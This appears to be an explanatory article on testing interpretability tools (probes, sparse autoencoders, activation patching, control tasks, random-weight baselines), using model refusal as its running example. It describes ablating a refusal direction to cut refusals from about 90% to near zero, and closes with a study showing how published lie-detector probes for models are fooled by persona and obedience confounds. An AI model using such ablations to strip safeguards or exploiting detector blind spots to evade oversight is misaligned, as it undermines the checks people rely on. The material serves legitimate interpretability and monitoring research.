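# Validity of interpretability tools: prediction, causation and practical use

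## What does it mean to read a model's internals?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The field exists because training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that determine how a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, behaves. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

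An interpretability tool turns some of the numbers a model computes while it runs into something a person can use, such as a score, a label or a sentence. People may claim that this readout predicts what the model will do, identifies something the model relies on, or helps someone do a job better. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, so each claim needs its own test.

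### Layers, positions and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96). After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

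Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer add to these vectors instead of overwriting them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process in a way that most later work has adopted. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. If h(ℓ) is the vector at some position after layer ℓ, then

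h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between positions, and m(ℓ) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. The residual stream at any layer therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

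An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. Most of the tools below work on the residual stream, though researchers also record the separate outputs of attention and MLP blocks. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 9,600 residual-stream vectors in GPT-3, one per layer and position, so researchers have to choose which ones to read. They often choose those at the end of the prompt, because attention in models of this type carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt.

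### Why researchers look for directions

Reading an activation entry by entry works badly because, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be easier to interpret, since they have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

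Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector w with as many entries as the activation h, and the dot product w·h (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures how far h extends along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to such a direction. The dot product then gives the concept's strength in the activation, and adding more of the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. In the strong form of the hypothesis, every activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds support for a weaker form in which only some concepts work this way. Its counterexamples include features spread over several interacting subspaces.

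Even where the idea holds, directions can interfere with each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more concepts than an activation has entries. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, an activation with 10 units of the second concept and none of the first will still score 1 on the first.

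### A probe for refusal

Chat models decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A developer might want to know, before the model writes a word, whether it will refuse. Refusal is a convenient example because it is easy to recognise and researchers have studied it heavily, especially since 2024, when Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream mediates it in many models.

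The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and outputs a score. Researchers fit it to activations whose correct labels they already know, so they first collect those activations. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) ran 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at every layer but the last, at each of the last five token positions of the prompt. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. For these, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also averaged activations over all the tokens of that reasoning.

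Choosing the labels takes as much care as choosing the layer. The labels can record whether the request was harmful or whether the model refused it, and the two do not always agree. Two small models in *The price of knowing how a network computes* refused only 6% and 48% of the harmful requests, where a reply counted as a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appeared within its first 12 tokens. For the developer's purpose, the labels should record whether the model refused.

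The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activations for the refused requests, average those for the answered ones, and subtract the second average from the first. This is called the difference of class means. Suppose each activation has just two entries, and the averages are (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 2) for answered ones. Then w = (2, −1). A new request with activation h = (2.5, 0.5) scores w·h = 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. The point halfway between the two averages scores 2.5, so the new request falls on the refusal side.

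Logistic regression is the other common method. It converts the score into a probability of refusal, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Both methods give a linear probe, but their directions usually differ because only logistic regression accounts for how the activations scatter within each group.

The developer tests the probe on requests that were not used to fit it. Suppose four requests that the model refused score 4.5, 3.8, 2.9 and 1.7, and four that it answered score 3.1, 2.2, 1.4 and 0.6. With a cut-off at 2.5, the probe classifies three out of four correctly in each group. A different cut-off could give a different result, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request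 scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. In this example, 4.5 and 3.8 are each higher than all four answered scores, 2.9 is higher than three of them and 1.7 is higher than two. The refused request therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 13/16, or about 0.81. A tie would count as half a pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Adding 10 to every score would make the old cut-off useless but would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

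### Tools that need no labels, or answer in words

A probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. Its input is an activation, and its output is a much longer list of numbers, z, nearly all of them zero. Each non-zero number gives the strength of one feature, meaning one direction from a large dictionary that the SAE has learned, and the weighted sum of those directions approximately rebuilds the activation. Researchers fit an SAE to large numbers of unlabelled activations by minimising

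‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises that sum. The features come without names. A person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and propose one. In the refusal case one would search the dictionary for features that are active on refused requests and zero on the rest. The work behind *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) started from the other end, computing refusal directions first and then decomposing them into SAE features.

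Activation verbalisers are language models that put an activation into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers to answer questions about activations. The prompt names the layer, holds a placeholder for each activation and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The developer could ask whether the model is about to decline. The training data contained about a million examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used neither questions nor known answers. They trained their verbaliser to write a short description of an activation from which a second model can rebuild it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account of the method for general readers, reports that the descriptions can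 be wrong and that some mention phrases that never occurred in the text.

### Interventions

An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, whereas probes, SAEs and verbalisers leave the model unchanged. Its input is the activation and a rule for editing it, and its output is what the model then does, which the researcher compares with an unedited run. Often the only thing to fit is a direction, which can come from a probe.

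Steering adds a multiple of the direction, so that h becomes h + αw, where α sets the strength. With a refusal direction and a positive α, the expected effect is more refusals. Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h − (w·h / w·w) w

For the invented request above, w·h is 4.5 and w·w is 5, so the edit subtracts 0.9 × (2, −1) and leaves (0.7, 1.4), which has a score of zero. Researchers can also ablate a whole component of the network by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the options for the replacement value. Researchers can also take the value from another input, which is called patching. The developer would record an activation while the model processes a harmless request, insert it at the same layer and position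 while the model processes a harmful one, and see whether the model still refuses.

### Three questions for the refusal probe

One way to test a reading of a model's internals is to check whether it predicts new cases. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) built difference-of-means directions from general harmful and harmless requests in six open-weight models. On new requests of the same sort, the directions separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. The researchers then tested whether the same directions predicted which social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm a model would refuse to engage with. They had kept these subjects out of the fitting data. Across three datasets, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B. The second test changed both the texts and the target, from harmfulness to refusal, and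 those targets are separable inside models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) removed the refusal direction from the activations of four chat models and fitted a new classifier for harmful intent, which reached an AUROC of 0.949 in one model and above 0.99 in the other three.

A property is decodable if some probe can predict it from the activations, even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its answer. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example and distinguish the claim that "refusal is decodable from this layer" from the claim that the layer computes refusal. Testing the second claim requires an intervention. When Goel and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 95% to 12% for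 Phi-4-mini and from 87% to 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a random direction instead left the rates at 94% and 89%.

Whether a finding like this helps anyone depends on what it is used for. Goel and colleagues tested whether suppressing refusal would give people in distress better replies. They ablated the direction on a sample of posts weighted towards those the models had refused, and had another language model check the replies for faults such as inattention or inaccurate information. The share of replies with at least one fault rose in five of six comparisons, including from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini on Reddit posts. A response protocol developed with clinicians and placed in the prompt, which requires no access to activations, significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The researchers did not test the probe as an alarm, for example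 to pass likely refusals to a human, and its value for that use would need a separate trial.

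## What can a reading be claimed to show?

A researcher who reports that a probe "finds refusal" in a model may be making any of four claims, each about a different quantity.

- Predictive accuracy is how well the readout predicts a stated target on data that nobody used to fit it. The quantity is a hit rate or an AUROC. It means little until the researcher names the target, since a readout can match one target well and another badly.
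- Causal relevance is the extent to which changing what the readout refers to changes the model's behaviour. The quantity is a difference between edited and unedited runs, such as a fall in the share of requests refused.
- Practical usefulness is how much better a person or system does a real task with the tool than with the best alternative. The quantity is a difference in performance, and it depends on the task and the alternative as much as on the tool.
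- A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the model's behaviour. "It refused because it took the request to be harmful" is true or false of a particular refusal. Over many refusals, the quantity is the share of such statements that are true.

### A model with two activations

A model small enough to work out by hand shows that one of these claims can be true when another is false. A concept c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model has two activations, h₁ and h₂. h₁ equals c plus noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and h₂ always equals c. The model outputs "yes" if h₁ is positive and "no" if it is negative.

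A probe on h₂ recovers c every time. It also predicts the model's output with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. When c is +1, the model answers yes whenever the noise is above −1, which happens 84% of the time, and the same holds in reverse when c is −1.

The output nevertheless does not depend on h₂. Setting h₂ to −1 or to 1,000 leaves the model's answer unchanged, while setting h₁ to any positive number always produces a yes. Yet a probe on h₁ recovers c only 84% of the time, so a researcher who chose between the two activations by how well a probe recovers c from them would choose h₂, even though it has no effect on the answer.

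How useful h₂ is depends on what the reader already knows and wants to find out. Reading h₂ raises accuracy from 50% to 84% for someone forecasting the answer before the model gives it. Someone who has already seen the output learns nothing more about it from h₂. For someone who wants to know c itself and would otherwise go by the output, reading h₂ raises accuracy from 84% to 100%. But h₂ does not explain the answer in any of these cases, so "It answered yes because h₂ was positive" is false even on the runs where h₂ predicted the yes.

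### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds: association, intervention and counterfactual. He arranges them as a ladder because evidence from one rung does not by itself settle a question on a higher one. *What's your Use Case?* used this hierarchy to break the goal of mechanistic interpretability into separate claims, each evaluated by its own method. Joshi and colleagues apply the hierarchy to refusal. In their notation, x is the prompt, h is an activation (or a representation computed from it) and y indicates whether the model refuses.

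On the rung of association, the researcher only records what happens and asks whether h predicts y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

A positive result shows that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the model represents it there. An earlier layer might carry some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal, as c affects both h₂ and the output in the small model. Much of the early work on probes provides this kind of evidence. According to Barez and colleagues, between 2016 and 2019 it catalogued many kinds of information present in activations.

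On the rung of intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h′ and lets the rest of the computation run. The quantity of interest is

p(y | do(h := h′))

which the researcher compares with p(y) or with the result of some other edit. The "do" marks the difference between finding an activation at a value and putting it there. In the small model, the chance of a yes is 84% when h₂ happens to be +1 and 50% when someone sets it to +1. The refusal ablation by Goel and colleagues is evidence of this kind. It supports the statement that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the direction is the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals).

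A counterfactual question concerns one run that has already happened. Suppose the model complied with a jailbreak prompt x₀. Would it have refused the same prompt if the activation h had been h′? Joshi and colleagues write the answer as y with the subscript h ← h′, evaluated at x₀. Even a correct answer covers only that run and doesn't by itself show how the model would respond to other prompts.

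Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions of the actual run, action changes the variable in question, and prediction works out the result with the background conditions held fixed. In one run of the small model, c = +1 and h₁ = 1.3, so the model answers yes and the noise must have been 0.3. If c had been −1 with the same noise, h₁ would have been −0.7 and the model would have answered no. In another run, c = +1 and h₁ = 2.5, so the noise was 1.5. Changing c to −1 would have left h₁ at 0.5, and the model would still have answered yes. An experiment that sets c over many runs finds that changing it from +1 to −1 lowers the share of yes answers from 84% to 16%, but it doesn't show that the answer would have changed in the first run and not in the second.

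Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out the action step but lacks the structural model that the other two steps need, so most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional results presented as counterfactuals. This seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. With the weights, the prompt and any random choices fixed, a network repeats the same computation, so rerunning it with one activation edited shows what would have happened on that prompt. The objection is stronger for claims about concepts. In a real network, the "noise" is everything else about the prompt, and there is no single way to make a request harmless while leaving everything else about it the same. Joshi and colleagues list when patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open question.

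### Estimands and identifiability

An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. An estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. If the question is whether a layer affects refusal, the estimand is the difference between p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal when the layer's activation is set to h′, and p(y), the probability without that intervention. Probe accuracy instead estimates how well a probe can predict a label from the layer's activations, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise.

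An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence is consistent with only one value for it. Hypotheses about a model form an equivalence class if they fit the results of every available observation and intervention equally well. If hypotheses in the same class imply different values for the estimand, more evidence of the same kind will not determine which is right. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

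Even with unlimited data on the average effects of interventions, we cannot tell how often changing c would reverse the small model's answer. If we replace h₁ = c + noise with h₁ = c × (1 + noise), h₁ keeps the same distribution for each value of c, because the noise is symmetric around zero. Setting c, h₁ or h₂ also has the same average effects. But changing c now always reverses the answer, whereas in the original version it would reverse only 81% of the yes answers given when c is +1.

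Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem in practice. Different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well with equally few features, so a low reconstruction error does not show that a given feature is a unit the model itself uses. A good label does not show this either, because labels are tested on prediction, usually of when the feature is active.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example where the choice between two labels matters. A translation model turns "the doctor" into the Spanish masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that makes the output masculine. In the invented training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. But only "doctor" implies that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about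 female doctors or male nurses could show which label fits better.

For this reason, Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and under small changes to the conditions. It is predictive if researchers can use it to say in advance what the model will do in untested conditions. This is a stricter sense of prediction than the usual one in machine learning, where any label a probe outputs counts. Both descriptions of the translation neuron can be reproducible, so researchers can only choose between them by testing their different predictions on new data.

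A position paper scores four families of methods on reproducibility, falsifiability and prediction, and none meets all three standards. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on the others, fail on all three. Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts labelled by experts, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. These scores are judgements, and another group might well score the methods differently.

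### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, placing both on the ladder. They counted "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims they could score. The gap was two rungs in 12.4%, as when a paper reports a probing result as "the model encodes X". In papers on circuit discovery, which look for the components that carry out a task, the wording was above the method in 64% of claims on average, compared with 35% in applied papers.

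The figures measure wording, not whether the findings are correct. Many researchers use "encodes" loosely, to mean that a probe can read something. The study also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the researchers stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47%. Language models did the coding, and the seven that classified every claim agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

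### When an activation represents something

"Represents" is the hardest of these words to define. In machine learning, people often call any internal state a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three of their criteria into experiments. Under these criteria, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not insist that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

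The test for information is a probe that succeeds on new inputs. Mutual information gives this a precise meaning. For a property Z and activations h, it is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The average error of a probe, measured as cross-entropy, can't fall below H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. In the small model, h₂ carries one full bit about c, the most it could.

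Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention. The intervention must make probes for that property less certain, leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged, and make the output worse in the expected way. In an example Harding takes from a referee, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the intervention removes the information about singular and plural, each word should end up near 50%. A switch to "was" at 99% might also be a worse answer, but it would not show that the model had been using grammatical number.

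A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation and checking whether the model's output improves. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. Editing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun should then make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a small network that labels things as the same or different, and suggests that the network may give a wrong label partly because it treats two different inputs as the same.

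By these criteria, h₂ carries information about c but fails the use criterion. If the task is to report c, h₁ meets all three criteria. It carries less information about c than h₂ does, but the model uses it to produce its answer. Noise reverses the sign of h₁ on 16% of runs, and restoring the correct sign on those runs also corrects the answer.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also argues that carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but nobody would say it represents the ink. Yetman's four conditions, meant to be jointly sufficient, also require that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the internal state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Neither misrepresentation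 nor success is required. Someone who holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but the map still represents Toronto. If that is right, an ablation test that looks only for worse performance could miss a representation that a model reliably uses to get a task wrong.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's decision can be convincing without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. A text generator trained on explanations written by people tends to produce plausible ones, but this training does not make them faithful. The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,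 with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it.

They therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not measure it either. Their example is an invented tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model relied on.

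The tests that researchers do use also rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many studies rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. But Lee and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically and work very differently inside. Different explanations would then be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

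### Whether one claim implies another

In most cases, one of the four claims does not imply another. Predictive accuracy, for example, implies none of the other three. The activation h₂ predicts the output but does not affect it, explain it or help someone who can already see the output.

An activation can also be causally relevant without being predictive. Suppose the model has a third activation, h₃, that is zero on every normal run, and the output is the sign of h₁ + h₃. Setting h₃ to 100 almost guarantees a yes, so h₃ is causally relevant. But because h₃ never varies on normal runs, a probe on it predicts nothing, and it explains none of the differences between the model's normal answers. Causal relevance does not imply usefulness either. Goel and colleagues could switch off most refusals, but doing so usually made the replies to people in distress worse.

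The invented highlighting tool is useful without being faithful because it carries information about whether the model is right, rather than about which words mattered. More generally, if a readout's content improves a user's decision, the readout must carry information relevant to that decision, even if its label describes something else.

A faithful explanation may also not help with prediction. Suppose c is −1, the noise is +1.5 and the model answers yes. The model answered yes because the noise outweighed the concept. That explanation is true, but it doesn't help predict the next answer, because the noise will be different. A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful either. A full record of a network's arithmetic accurately describes how it reached its answer, but as Harding observes, such a low-level account reveals very little about how the system handles higher-level properties.

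The inference from faithful explanation to causal relevance comes closest to holding. If an activation produced an answer, changing the activation should normally change the answer. The exception is a network with a backup component that takes over when a researcher disables the first. The output then stays the same, even though the first component produced it on the original run.

Some researchers would judge a tool by its usefulness alone. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes close to this view because it measures progress by "empirical feedback on proxy tasks". Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at that goal.

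## When does a high prediction score mean what it seems to mean?

A high score can mislead, even though predictive accuracy looks like the easiest of the four claims to test. A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.98 by memorising words, picking up the wording of a prompt or tracking the length of a reply. Each of these problems needs its own check, because the score looks the same in every case.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

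Early probing studies often tested what grammatical information language models represent. In part-of-speech tagging, a common test, the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. An activation usually reveals which word it came from, so a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "ate" is a verb. It will then score well even on a model that does not separate nouns from verbs.

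In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They then fitted the same kind of probe to the real tags and to the random ones, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control-task gap is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

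A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so it could have memorised most of what it needed for the real tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on the real tags fell only to 97.2%, while the gap rose to 16.6. Accuracy and the gap also ranked ELMo's layers differently. With the linear probe, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but a smaller gap (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

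Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of a message. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. They can use a probe to compress the message. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 1 bit when p is 0.5. In the version that is simplest to compute, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without a probe. Both sides fit a probe to that block and use it to encode the next one, then refit on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

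L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁) is the probability that a probe fitted to the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next one. If the activations make the rule easy to find, a few examples are enough and the later blocks are cheap. Random tags stay expensive for longer, because the probe has to see each word before it can predict its tag.

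Message length separated the two tasks where accuracy did not. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. One layer up, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags took fewer bits to send with all ten.

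Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if the aim is to measure the mutual information between the activations and the tags, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode it. Any probe gives only a lower bound on this information, so the best-performing probe, whatever its size, gives the closest estimate. But the argument also undercuts probing, because a network computes its activations from the sentence, and processing cannot add information. If no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, its activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore estimated how much more information BERT's activations contain about the tags than the word's identity alone does. For parts of speech, they found a gain in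 only five of eleven languages.

Which view is right depends on the claim. A large probe that does well on new data suits someone who only needs predictions. But a claim about how the model organises its information concerns how easily a probe can extract the property, which mutual information does not measure. Pimentel and colleagues themselves wanted a formal definition of "ease of extraction", and message length is one candidate.

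Control tasks also have a weakness. Their random tags depend only on the identity of the word, which the activations encode, so a high control score is partly due to the activations and not only to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the usual classifier with a prompted language model, which scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by that gap, it was the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

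Recent work tailors the control to a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

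A shuffled-label control can also serve the simpler purpose of checking the experiment for leaks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and the control probes stayed at the baseline while nearly all the real ones scored close to 100%. Labels shuffled this way follow no rule that carries over to new sequences, so even a very large probe should fail on them. If it succeeds, information has probably leaked from the test data. The control works well for this, but it does not measure how much a probe can memorise.

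### Untrained networks also score well

A researcher can also keep the real labels and randomise the activations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that the two kinds of control are equivalent for choosing between probes. A related test is to randomise the model's weights and check whether the finding still holds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, but they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a version of BERT with random weights. A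 simple probe trained on its activations predicted whether a film review was positive with better than chance accuracy.

Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews. Voita and Titov had seen the same effect in ELMo, where part-of-speech probes scored 95.7% with random weights above the word layer, compared with 97.8% for the trained model.

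To test a finding against this possibility, Méloux and colleagues give a model new random weights B times and run the whole analysis on each copy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained model is 85% accurate, and a probe on one of 20 random copies matches that accuracy. Then p is 2/21, or about 0.095. The lowest possible p with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single match puts p above the usual 5% threshold.

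Three experiments compared trained models with 20 random copies. In the first, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment in film reviews far better than chance, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, which by themselves predicted location better than chance. The trained model clearly outperformed these copies only in its final layers.

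A probe that fails the test is still as accurate as it was, but there is no longer a reason to credit its score to something the model learned in training. The failure also suggests that a classifier working directly on the text might do as well. Méloux and colleagues call passing the test "a very low bar". In particular, passing does little to rule out confounds, since a trained model may represent the confound better than a random one does.

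### When the probe reads a confound

Lie detectors show how a confound can produce a good score. Many are probes fitted to activations from a model told to be honest or dishonest. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on role-play. They had three models answer factual yes-or-no questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered falsely, which left 8,916 answers.

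Here a lie is any statement that contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition for safety reasons, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. One could object that an actor playing a flat-earther is not lying.

When each answer followed the prompt that produced it, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

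They also built a test in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction. The model receives a question such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the published probes and a new one from von Klinski and colleagues.

| Data used to fit the probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
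|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

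An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. All but one of the published probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception ranked answers backwards when each answer stayed with its own prompt.

The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt instructed the model to answer wrongly, and each answer was labelled as correct or incorrect. Obedience therefore no longer implied truth, so the perfect score in the last column is expected. The 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

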